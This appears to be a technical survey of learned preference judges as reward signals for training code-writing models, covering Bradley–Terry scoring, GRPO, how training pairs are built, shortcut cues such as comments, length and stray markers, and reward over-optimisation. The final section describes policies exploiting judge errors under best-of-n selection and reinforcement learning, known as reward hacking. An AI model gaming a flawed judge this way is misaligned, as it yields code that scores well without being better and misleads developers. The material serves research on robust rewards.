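# Learned Preference Judges as Reward Signals for Optimising Code

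## What a learned code judge is and how its verdict becomes a reward

A learned preference judge for code is a machine-learning model that reads two programs and predicts which is better. Developers train it on pairs of programs for the same task, with the better one in each pair labelled. They then use its verdicts for code optimisation, which includes improving either a single program or the model that writes programs, on a chosen quality such as correctness, speed or readability.

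Code-writing language models commonly learn by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several programs for a task. Each program gets a numerical reward, and an update makes the programs with high rewards more likely next time. The reward mostly comes from unit tests, which run the program on an input and compare its output with the expected one. A program that passes every test gets 1, and any other program gets 0. Few kinds of evidence about software are as strong as a test result, so replacing tests with a model's judgment needs a justification.

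### Why grade code without running it

Good tests are scarce, and machine-written ones are a poor substitute. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the same model once on 24,000 contest problems with verified tests and once on synthetic problems with automatically generated tests. The synthetic run used nearly twice as much data but scored 2.9 points lower on average. The problems also differed, so the tests may not explain the whole gap. Part of the problem is that test generation can be circular. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) note in *Themis* that many test generators rely on agreement among model outputs, and that the resulting tests are often brittle or wrong.

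A lot of code also won't run on its own. Paul and colleagues note that code without external dependencies is very rare in practice, and that a lone fragment of Rust, Go or Swift cannot build because these languages compile whole modules. A program may need a graphics processor or an exact library version, and *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) observes that these requirements are hard to infer from the source text.

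Another reason, probably the weakest, is the time and storage needed to run code. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repair bugs in whole repositories. One existing collection of about 2,400 such tasks takes up 6 terabytes of container images, the packaged environments in which the code runs. In the paper's container baseline, preparing an environment took about 90 seconds per attempt, and computing the reward took about another 15. But engineers are solving this problem without judges. *SWE-MiniSandbox* replaced containers with a lighter form of isolation, which cut preparation to about 23 seconds and storage to roughly 5% of what containers needed.

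Even a well-engineered test cannot measure readability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the automated tests of a standard benchmark. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after an adjustment for their strictness (they accepted only 68% of human patches that had already been merged). Some rejections concerned style and project standards, while others concerned bugs that the tests had missed. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, so the current size of the gap is unknown, but it is fairly clear that patches can pass the tests and still fall short of what maintainers accept. Speed is an intermediate case, because it can be timed, but Paul and colleagues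 warn that timings are noisy outside a tightly controlled environment.

Human developers would be too slow to replace the learned judge during training. Liu and colleagues had 18 developers compare pairs of programs. Each developer needed 7.8 minutes per pair, and even with three developers on every pair, between 15.1% and 40.3% of the tasks remained unsolved. Each update in the set-up of Yuan and colleagues uses 16 tasks with 8 attempts each. Comparing every pair of attempts at the same task would mean 448 comparisons, or about 58 hours of one developer's time, for each update.

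### Judges that compare and judges that score

A judge is any model that grades code by reading it. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written grading instructions, while a learned judge is trained to grade code. The training data are constructed pairs, in which the same procedure supplies both programs and the label. For example, a pair might come from a commit that improved a program or from a bug that someone inserted on purpose.

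A pairwise judge takes both programs as input at once. Liu and colleagues built one that takes four inputs: the task, program A, program B and a criterion, which is the quality to compare them on. It answers with a single token, "A" or "B", and the more probable token is the verdict. A second version writes out its reasons before it decides, which takes more compute. *JURIST* (2026) describes a small trained judge that also reasons first, and argues that assessing running time and edge cases requires some reasoning.

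A scalar reward model takes one program and returns one number. The judges trained by Zhu et al. and Paul et al. are of this type. Those of Paul et al. also take a criterion stated in words, which can be correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability combined.

Prompted judges do badly when they grade programs one at a time. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model gave both programs in a pair the same mark in 56% of cases and put the right one ahead in only 27%. In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) checked 500 pairs and got 86% accuracy from side-by-side comparison, against 59% from separate marks. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *V1* that this happens because a model with nothing to compare against has no stable scale and tends to overrate wrong programs that look plausible.

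Scalar judges are not worse in general. On the benchmark of Paul and colleagues, the strongest judges are all trained scalar models, ahead of models that write out a grade in text, partly because text grades are so coarse. A trained scalar model has learned its scale from comparisons, although it scores only one program at a time.

### From pairs to a number

A label records which program is better and not by how much, yet a scalar model has to return a number. The bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the judge's score of program A. Then

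P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any gap between scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 2 and 1 give σ(1), or 0.73.

Training minimises the loss −ln P(better beats worse), averaged over all the pairs. If the program with score 2 is labelled better, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the other program is labelled better, the judge has ranked the pair wrongly, so the probability of the labelled outcome is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training corrects the gap between the two scores in proportion to one minus that probability, which is 0.27 for the correctly ranked pair, 0.73 for the wrongly ranked pair, and less than 0.05 once the program labelled better leads by 3. Pairs that the judge already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect, and training concentrates on mistakes and close calls.

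The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73. Because every comparison stays within one task, each task can also have its own offset. A score of 2 therefore does not mean that a program works, and a program that scores 2 on one task may be worse than one that scores 1 on another. Paul and colleagues add a loss term that keeps the sum of the two scores near zero. This stops the scale from drifting, but it puts zero at the midpoint of a training pair rather than at the border between working and broken code.

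### Choosing a program, or training the model that writes it

The simpler use of a judge is best-of-n selection, which samples n programs for a task, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, and the result can never be better than the best program in the sample. A scalar model scores each program in one pass. Zhu and colleagues report a tenfold cut in waiting time compared with methods that write and run tests.

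Selection takes more judgements with a pairwise judge, because n programs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight programs and 120 for sixteen. Singh and colleagues use only 16 to 48 comparisons for sixteen programs. They first compare every program with a minimum number of others, then match programs with similar current scores, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does, because another verdict is most informative when two programs are nearly tied. Zhou and colleagues instead compare each program with four random opponents and fit the Bradley–Terry scores that make the observed wins most probable. They use the formula here only to summarise verdicts, not for training. They prefer it to counting wins because a count would make a program that happened to draw weak opponents look strong.

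For training, most of the work in this area uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and samples a group of answers to the same task, so that each answer has the others as its yardstick. The advantage of answer i, in the notation of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is

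A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits how much changing an answer's probability can improve the training objective in a single update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

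A scalar score can go into this formula with little change. Zhu and colleagues first check mechanically that the response contains exactly one block of code and that the code parses. A response that fails this check gets a reward of 0. One that passes with a score of r gets ln(1 + e^r), which is 2.13 for a score of 2 and 0.05 for a score of −3, so even the worst program that passes gets a higher reward than one that fails. They include the check because a judge that reads code without running it may give a high score to plausible code with broken syntax, which a test run would reject immediately.

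### Four programs and six comparisons

Pairwise verdicts must be converted into a reward for each program. Suppose the policy writes four programs, A to D, to find the median of a list. The judge compares all six pairs and prefers A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D. Each program's reward is the share of its three comparisons that it won. The mean reward is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 0.373.

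| Program | Wins | Win rate (reward) | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.500 | 1.34 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | −0.167 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.500 | −1.34 |

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this win-rate reward to train a model that writes research reports, as a baseline for its own tournament, which needs less compute. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the matching derivation, showing that averaging an answer's pairwise scores against the rest of its group and then standardising yields exactly a GRPO advantage.

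If all four programs return the wrong median, the table stays the same. A is only slightly better than the others, but it still gets an advantage of 1.34 and becomes more likely. Under a test reward, all four would earn 0, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

A scalar model doesn't escape this, because GRPO subtracts the mean and so throws away whatever absolute information the scores held. Scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2 give the four advantages in the table. So do scores of −5, −6, −7 and −8. So, for practical purposes, do four nearly identical programs whose scores lie a thousandth apart, since the division by the standard deviation blows a tiny spread up to full size. (Some variants of GRPO leave the division out for reasons of this sort.)

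Researchers disagree about how bad this is. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) regards it as an error, arguing that a failed answer should never get a positive advantage. A failed answer gets one whenever it scores above the mean of a weak group, which happens often on hard tasks and early in training. *CoRPO* instead subtracts the higher of the group mean and a fixed threshold for correctness. That works if the reward scale has a point that means "correct", but win rates and raw Bradley–Terry scores have no such point.

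*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-RM* (2025) both object that tests give the same reward to attempts with the same outcome, although one failed repair may have found the faulty file and another may have found nothing. Wu, Zhao and colleagues run the tests first, then use the policy itself as a prompted judge to compare the failed attempts with each other. They fit Bradley–Terry scores to the verdicts and convert them into a bonus between −0.15 and 0.15. A passing attempt earns 1, so no failure can overtake it. In a group where every attempt failed, though, keeping the bonus small does little to limit its effect, because GRPO standardises rewards within the group. Under their procedure, four failures with evenly spaced scores get bonuses of 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. Standardising turns these into advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the best failure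 is reinforced about as strongly as a passing attempt would be.

The method still helped on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of tasks with the bonus and 32.1% without it. This was a favourable case because the judge had access to the reference solution. The result shows that rewarding the best of several failed attempts can help when the judge can distinguish progress from superficial polish, which is hard to do without a reference solution.

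The win rates in a group of four programs always add up to 2, however good or bad the programs are, so the average reward stays at 1/2 throughout training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that with such rewards, GRPO trains the policy to produce answers that beat the others in their group, while the group's average reward stays constant. The policy may well improve, but the reward curve won't show it, so Yang and colleagues measured progress with a separate evaluation instead.

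### Circular preferences

The judge's six verdicts in the example could have been inconsistent, though we assumed they were not. A judge is transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Scalar models are always transitive because they compare numerical scores. A pairwise judge evaluates each pair separately, and nothing in its construction makes its verdict on A and C consistent with the other two.

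One source of cycles is a conflict between criteria. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the classic voting example, which applies directly to code. Suppose three programs rank A > B > C by correctness, B > C > A by speed, and C > A > B by readability. A judge that follows the majority of the criteria prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although each criterion is consistent on its own. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports widespread cycles in benchmark results for language models when accuracy and efficiency measures are both counted as votes.

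Noise is another source of cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that cycles are more common among items of similar quality, and several samples from one policy for one task are often similar in quality. The evidence on how common cycles are overall is mixed, and it comes from general text, not code. *ELSPR* (2025) describes significant intransitivity even in GPT-4, whereas *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured a rate of only 0.02 for GPT-4o in one configuration. The latter paper also found that when the judge wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy rose but cycles became more common, so a more accurate judge is not always more consistent.

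With the same four programs, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, the win rates become 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, and the advantages become 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. Training still pushes D down but doesn't distinguish among the other three. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores doesn't help, since the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. In best-of-n selection, the tie-break chooses among them, and in a knockout among the three, whichever program sits out the opening match wins.

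Making fewer comparisons can hide the problem. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes two ways to collect verdicts, both of which judge each pair in both orders to offset a preference for whichever answer comes first. For eight answers, comparing every pair takes 56 calls, while comparing each answer with one randomly chosen pivot takes 14. But the cycle above produces the ranking C, A, B when A is the pivot and A, B, C when B is the pivot, and neither ranking reveals the cycle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines the same weakness in leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed baseline, and uses tournaments to address it.

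A cycle can also keep the policy from settling during training. A policy that mostly writes programs like A gains by moving towards C, then towards B, then back to A. Gao and colleagues describe the one-beats-another part of a pairwise reward as a rotational field, so the GRPO update does not necessarily move towards the maximum of any fixed objective. Naming a single criterion in the judge's input, as Liu and colleagues do, removes conflict between criteria as a cause of cycles, but not noise between near-equal programs.

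## How code pairs are constructed and what their labels mean

A learned judge picks up whatever reliably separates the programs labelled better from those labelled worse in its training pairs. This may be the quality named in the criterion or something that tends to accompany it. Which one the judge learns depends largely on how developers made the pairs. Some procedures run both programs and compare the results, while others run nothing and rely on a developer's commit or another model's opinion.

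### Commits

A commit is a saved change to a code base, with a short message describing it. Each commit has a before and an after version of the code, so public repositories contain a vast number of ready-made pairs. Liu and colleagues justify using these pairs by arguing that software usually improves as developers revise it.

Their method, Commit-Instruct, gives each commit to a large language model (Llama-3-70B-Instruct), which they call the critic. The critic first explains what the change does, then answers yes or no to whether it clearly improves the code. A "no" removes the commit. For each remaining commit, the critic writes a training example with a task description, a criterion, a weaker program and an improved one. The procedure produced 20,641 pairs from 22,469 Python commits with permissive licences, and the critic rejected the other commits.

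Two of the published cases show how much the pairs and their labels depend on the critic. In one, a developer had replaced file-format strings such as "application/pdf" with named constants, and the critic judged this more maintainable and readable. The critic then wrote its own pair of functions instead of using the developer's code. The original function looked up a converter, called it and returned the result, but both rewritten functions return the converter without calling it. Both also use a module called `conversions` that neither imports, so as printed neither would run on its own. The label is still reasonable, since named constants are easier to maintain, but it applies to code that nobody has executed.

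In the other case, a developer had wrapped an import so that a missing package would no longer stop the program. The critic rejected the change as minor, though it probably matters to anyone without the package. A wrongly rejected commit does less harm than a wrong label, but the filter may well bias the data towards improvements that are easy to see in the text of the code.

Paul and colleagues apply stricter checks in Themis-CodePreference, a collection of more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages. For its commit pairs, they start from public GitHub commits that change a single file. Language models suggest search terms for each of the five criteria, and small classifiers trained on the resulting commits look for more of the same kind. Paul and colleagues then keep only commits that were merged by the maintainers of a repository with at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10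 reported issues, and that nobody later reverted. Several language models must also agree that the commit has one clear purpose. Finally, a model writes a task description that fits both versions of the code.

Developers wrote the code in these pairs, and the merge is evidence that a maintainer accepted the change. The single-purpose rule matters because a commit that both fixes a bug and tidies the names is not clear evidence about either kind of change. The label "faster" means only that the commit was meant to speed up the code, and nobody in this procedure times it. Commits also provide few speed pairs. The benchmark that Paul and colleagues built with the same pipeline has 1,371 commit pairs on style and only 238 on running time.

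### Revisions by a stronger model

Liu and colleagues' second method, Critic-Evol, needs no commits. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes a first attempt at each of 50,661 programming tasks, because Liu and colleagues want drafts that usually work but leave room for improvement. The 70-billion-parameter critic then reviews the attempt, names one significant weakness in correctness, speed, security or conciseness, turns that weakness into a criterion, and writes a better version. Liu and colleagues instruct it to ignore trivial issues like missing type hints, and to stop if it finds nothing worth fixing. It revised 82.1% of the attempts, which gave 41,595 pairs.

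In the published example, the first attempt counts the words in a text with a loop and a dictionary. The critic replaces the loop with `Counter`, a class from Python's standard library, and calls the result more concise and more efficient. Readers can see whether the code is more concise. The efficiency claim may well be true, but Critic-Evol never times either program. The same model picks the criterion, writes the revision and labels it as better. Critic-Evol doesn't run tests either, so a revision that breaks a working program would still enter the data as the better half of a pair.

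Liu and colleagues also tried drafts and critics of equal size. They trained a 12-billion-parameter judge on each set of pairs and measured its accuracy on their own benchmark, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Draft model | Critic | Attempts the critic left alone | Correctness | Speed | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 70B | 17.9% | 59.8% | 70.5% | 95.7% | 75.3% |
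| 8B | 8B | 27.2% | 58.9% | 58.8% | 87.0% | 68.2% |
| 70B | 70B | 21.6% | 60.7% | 70.2% | 89.4% | 73.4% |

They attribute the higher share of unchanged attempts to self-bias, a model's tendency to favour its own output. Self-bias may contribute, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. An 8B critic may overlook faults that a 70B critic would catch, and a 70B draft presumably has fewer faults to find. The weak critic lowers accuracy by 7.1 points on average, whereas using the 70B model in both roles lowers it by 1.9. Accuracy on correctness stays within two points in all three rows, so a stronger critic seems to improve the pairs mostly on speed and security.

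### Injected bugs

Pairs can also be made by adding bugs to a good program. Code-Preference-Pairs, a public set of more than 55,000 pairs according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), was built by prompting a model to insert bugs into existing code. *RM-R1* (2025), which trains a reasoning judge partly on this set, mentions two further steps: swapping the broken and corrected versions, and deleting comments about the error. *RightDiff* (2026) explains that these comments are deleted because a model that inserts a bug may also leave a comment about it, and a judge could then identify the broken version by looking for the comment.

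Paul and colleagues also insert algorithmic and syntax errors into answers from existing datasets. A parser would easily catch the syntax errors, but such pairs train the judge to detect them.

Unlike pairs built from commits or revisions, the two programs in an injected-bug pair differ only at a known place, so their length and general style reveal little about which is correct. The label is still valid only if the original program worked and the edit changed what it does. For example, a loop might find the largest number in a list with the line `if x > best: best = x`. Changing `>` to `>=` looks like a classic bug, but the function still returns the same maximum for every list. Unless someone checks that a test can tell the two versions apart, the pair goes into the data with one version labelled as worse even though both return the same results.

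Bugs inserted on request may not resemble the mistakes a policy makes when it tries to write correct code. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing a policy's own passing and failing attempts, so their labels come from test results.

Some developers clean the labels afterwards. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) has a 397-billion-parameter model judge every pair, and discards the pairs where the model's verdict contradicts the label. This removes many wrongly labelled pairs, but also correctly labelled ones whose bugs are too subtle for the model to catch, and a judge could arguably learn the most from those.

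*RightDiff* filters pairs by difficulty for its reinforcement-learning stage, keeping those that an earlier version of its judge got right in two to six of eight tries. The filter removes pairs that the judge almost always got wrong, which should include many mislabelled pairs but also the hardest correctly labelled ones.

### Measured running time

Speed labels can come from timing programs rather than from anyone's opinion. In *Comparative Code Structure Analysis using Deep Learning for Performance Prediction*, Ramadan, Islam and colleagues (2021) collected 4.3 million correct solutions to 1,278 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site that runs each submission on a set of tests and reports its running time. They paired C++ solutions to the same problem and labelled each pair by which solution took longer on average. A program's running time in milliseconds is hard to predict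 because it depends on the machine and the input, but comparing two programs under the same conditions cancels much of that dependence.

Their judge was a classifier that compared programs' syntax trees, not a language model. A syntax tree shows how the constructs of a program nest inside one another, and the judge kept only the type of each node, such as a loop, a condition or an addition. It discarded names, comments and layout. It apparently also discarded the values of constants, in which case a loop that runs ten times looked the same as one that runs a million times. A neural network condensed each tree into a list of numbers by passing information between parent and child nodes, and the classifier compared the two lists. After training on solutions to a hundred different problems, the judge correctly picked the slower program in 73% of pairs of new solutions.

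The labels required no minimum gap in running time, so a difference of one millisecond counted as much as a difference of four seconds. For one of the nine problems that Ramadan and colleagues studied closely, the median solution took 9 milliseconds and the slowest took 29. Many labels for that problem must therefore depend on differences of a few milliseconds, which timing noise could easily produce. Accuracy rose when they evaluated only pairs with larger gaps, and approached 100% at a gap of one second. But they also found that very slow programs typically had loops or were much longer, so the judge may have relied on those features more than on estimates of running time.

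Their results also suggest caution about the size of pair collections. 2,048 submissions can form about 4.2 million ordered pairs. Adding more of these pairs to the training data raised accuracy by about 10% at first, then began to lower it. The pairs reuse the same programs, so their number greatly overstates how much independent information they hold.

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *ParEVO*, obtain slow–fast pairs from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revises programs and the search selects which to keep using tests and timings. They ran the search on 20 graph problems from another contest site and kept pairs of solutions from its history where the optimised program was at least 1.2 times as fast as the earlier one. They used the pairs in training the code-writing models themselves, not a separate judge, but the pairs have the form that a pairwise judge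 needs.

A threshold of this kind protects the labels against timing noise, but it also removes pairs with small runtime differences. A judge trained on the remaining pairs has no examples of these small differences, which are common when a policy writes eight similar programs for one task.

Even a careful timing holds only for the inputs and machine used. Liu and colleagues discuss a function that looks for repeated items in a list. It stops at the first repeat, but copies the rest of the list at every step. On the benchmark's test input, it was the faster of the two candidates. On a list with no repeats, it would never stop early and the copying would only slow it down, so the label could easily favour the other candidate.

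Measurements can also label pairs for other qualities, though a criterion's name may not match what was measured. For each contest problem, *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) pairs the fastest solution with the slowest, the one with the least branching with the one with the most, and the shortest with the longest. Each comparison gave about 3,400 pairs, which the paper uses to train code-writing models directly. The measurements are precise, but the paper calls the last criterion "conciseness" when it measures only length. It therefore favours a cryptic one-liner over a clear ten-line function, and a judge trained on the length pairs could predict their labels just by counting tokens.

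### Order, comments and stray markers

The order of the programs in a pair can reveal the label, whatever the pair's source. In a commit, the better version naturally comes second, so a pairwise judge trained on commits in that order could get every label right by always answering "B". Liu and colleagues include each pair in both orders, which doubles the data and ensures that position doesn't predict the label. Yang, Nie and colleagues put the faster program first or second at random. Ramadan and colleagues measured the benefit of including both orders by keeping the number of training pairs fixed and making half of them reversed copies of the other half. Accuracy improved by up to 2%, although the judge was trained on only half as many distinct pairs. Scalar models don't need these measures because they take one program at a time as input.

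Liu and colleagues delete comments from the Critic-Evol pairs, arguing that comments hardly affect the measured qualities and that model-written ones can make faulty code seem correct. They tested this choice on two judges, whose average accuracy was 70.4% and 69.1% when both the training and test programs had comments, and 75.7% and 73.5% when neither did. Restoring comments only in the test programs lowered accuracy on correctness by 4 to 6 points. When the smaller judge trained with comments, however, most of its loss in accuracy was on security, and its accuracy on correctness stayed about the same.

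Deleting comments looks like the better choice for judging correctness, speed and security. It causes a problem for readability, because good comments are part of what makes code readable, and a judge trained without them can't be expected to grade them.

The clearest documented shortcut is a stray chat-formatting marker that is unrelated to code. *RM-R1* examined a popular collection of 80,000 preference pairs and found that in one source, every rejected answer contained the marker and no accepted answer did. That source made up about 30% of the collection and covered mainly mathematics and code. A judge could reach perfect training accuracy on those pairs by searching for the marker. The collection's makers had already filtered it for quality, but checking whether each label is correct won't reveal this shortcut, because all the labels may be correct.

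### One pair and its shortcuts

A small example shows how several cues can point to the right answer at once. Both of these functions report whether a list contains a repeated item. Program A compares every item with every later one:

```python
def has_repeat(items):
    # compares every pair, slow on long lists
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
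                return True
    return False
```

Program B puts the items into a set, which drops repeats, and checks whether the set is smaller than the list:

```python
def has_repeat(items):
    # one pass with fast lookups
    return len(set(items)) < len(items)
```

On a list of 10,000 different items, A makes 49,995,000 comparisons, while B adds 10,000 items to a set. A timing on that list would give B the label "faster" by a huge margin. (If the first two items happen to be equal, A stops after a single comparison and wins. And B fails outright on items that Python cannot put in a set, such as lists, which a speed label doesn't reflect.)

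A judge could reach the verdict by counting the steps each program takes. But it could also do so without assessing speed, because B is shorter and uses a familiar Python idiom where A has nested loops, and the comments indicate which program is faster. The example pair that Yang, Nie and colleagues print has similar comments. One in the slow program marks the bottleneck in capital letters, and the fast program has one about not needing locking. If the training copies have the same comments, the model can use them to identify the faster program.

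Now take a second pair for the same task, without comments. Program C is a single line:

```python
def has_repeat(items):
    return any(items.count(x) > 1 for x in items)
```

Program D is longer and has a written-out loop:

```python
def has_repeat(items):
    seen = set()
    for x in items:
        if x in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(x)
    return False
```

C looks elegant, but `count` reads the whole list each time, which takes 100 million comparisons for 10,000 different items. D looks up each item once and is far faster.

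| Rule the judge might have learned | A against B | C against D |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the shorter program | Right | Wrong |
| Prefer a compact idiom to a written-out loop | Right | Wrong |
| Prefer the program whose comments promise speed | Right | No comments to use |
| Prefer the program that uses a set | Right | Right |
| Count the steps | Right | Right |

None of these rules depends on the order of the programs, so flipping the order does nothing against them. Deleting comments disables the rule based on comments, but the rules based on length and idiom remain. A judge that relies on those makes errors only on pairs like C and D. Even with such pairs in the collection, a judge might learn to prefer the program that uses a set, and that rule fails when a program rebuilds its set for every item. A collection of pairs can never rule out every shortcut, but it can include enough pairs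 on which the easy ones fail.

### What wrong labels do in training

Wrong labels strongly affect a scalar judge because Bradley–Terry training gives the most weight to pairs that the judge appears to get wrong. If the judge scores the truly better program 3 points higher, a wrong label has about twenty times the weight of a correct one, and it pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

Random label errors do limited damage. If a share ε of the labels on similar pairs is wrong, training settles where the judge gives the better program a winning probability of 1 − ε, which corresponds to a score gap of ln((1 − ε)/ε). The gap is 2.2 with 10% wrong labels and 0.85 with 30%. The judge becomes less confident, but it still ranks the programs correctly as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

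Systematic errors are worse. If a critic regularly labels idiomatic code as faster without timing it, its errors all favour idiomatic code, and wrong labels may outnumber correct ones on pairs like C and D. The judge then learns the critic's mistake, and training on more pairs from the same critic reinforces it.

Paul and colleagues add two terms to the loss, partly because most of their pairs don't come from the policy that the judge will later have to grade, which raises the risk that a policy finds programs the judge overrates. Write y⁺ for the better program, y⁻ for the worse one, x for the task and c for the criterion prompt. The loss for one pair is

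−ln σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) − λ ln p(y⁺ | c, x) + μ (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))²,

where each score r also depends on x and c, and λ and μ set the weight of the added terms. (The paper prints the last term with the opposite sign, which would reward large sums. Its description of the term as a regulariser requires the sign used here.)

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. In the second, p(y⁺ | c, x) is the probability that the same network, used as a language model, assigns to the better program. A scalar judge starts out as a language model, and training it to output a single number can erode what it learned about code. The second term counteracts this by also training the network to predict the better program.

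The third term keeps the sum of the two scores near zero. Scores of 2 and 1 incur a penalty of 9μ. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 incur none, and neither do scores of 10 and −10, so the term controls where the scores are centred but not how far apart they are. Paul and colleagues tried μ at 0.1 and 0.5 and found both too strong, because the scores bunched together and accuracy fell. With a weaker setting, the two added terms together raised the average accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter judge by about 2.6 points.

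### Naming the criterion

In 65% of the training examples that Paul and colleagues use, the criterion prompt c describes exactly one criterion. In another 20% it lists all five, and the remaining 15% have no prompt, so that the judge can also work without one.

Each criterion needs its own training data. A judge trained only on correctness pairs scored 58.8% on speed, not much better than guessing, while one trained only on speed pairs scored 82.7%. The prompt matters less. The full judge averaged 89.8%, and a version trained on the same pairs without criterion prompts averaged 87.9%, so for most pairs the judge can predict the label without being told which quality is being judged.

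Single-purpose commits probably explain much of this. A commit that makes code faster seldom makes it less correct or less secure, so a judge can often choose correctly with only a general sense of what improved code looks like. To learn to distinguish the criteria, a judge would need pairs on which they conflict, such as a fast program that is hard to read and a slow one that is easy to read. Each pair would appear once under each criterion, with opposite labels. None of the procedures described here is designed to produce such pairs.

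## What theory predicts when code is optimised against an imperfect judge

Even a judge trained on clean pairs overrates some programs and underrates others. These errors roughly cancel when programs are chosen at random. They stop cancelling under best-of-n selection, which favours both good programs and overrated ones, so the winner is usually somewhat good and somewhat overrated.

Suppose the judge's score is a program's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of eight programs then scores about 2.0 on average, of which 1.0 is quality and 1.0 is error. The highest-scoring of a hundred scores about 3.5, half of it quality and half error. The score overstates the gain in quality, but true quality still rises on average with every extra sample.

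True quality falls only if the judge's errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose one program in a hundred contains a pattern that doesn't work but that the judge ranks above everything else. Testing the judge on random pairs would hardly reveal this, since only 2% of pairs contain the pattern. But best-of-n selection picks the pattern whenever it appears, which happens on 8% of tasks with eight samples, 63% with a hundred and 99% with five hundred.

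*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general result: as the number of sampled programs, n, grows, the chance that the top-scoring program is correct approaches the share of correct programs at the very top of the judge's scale. The judge's accuracy at lower scores therefore stops mattering. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a proxy that is wrong only at high scores and finds that the true reward eventually falls as n increases.

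When a judge picks the best of n samples, the loss in true score can grow with the square root of n, and the judge's own verdicts don't reveal it. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that, by the judge's scores, the best of n beats a fresh sample with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99% for a hundred samples. Barring ties, this holds for every judge, including one that scores at random, because the fresh sample has a one in n + 1 chance of scoring highest.

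### The scaling laws of 2022

The standard measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which used general instructions, not code. Collecting human scores at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained much smaller proxy judges on 90% of the pairs, optimised answers against a proxy, and then used the gold model's score as the true score.

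They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, which is zero when both give every output the same probability. They defined distance as d = √KL.

For best-of-n selection, the divergence follows from n alone. Describe each program by u, the share of the policy's programs that score below it. Before selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. After selection its density is n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

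KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, closely followed two curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces that gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

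With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), or about 1.67, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.78 and about 43 samples.

| Samples n | KL | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The peak is quite flat, so stopping early loses little. Sixteen samples already give 97% of the best possible gain, whereas a thousand give about 80%.

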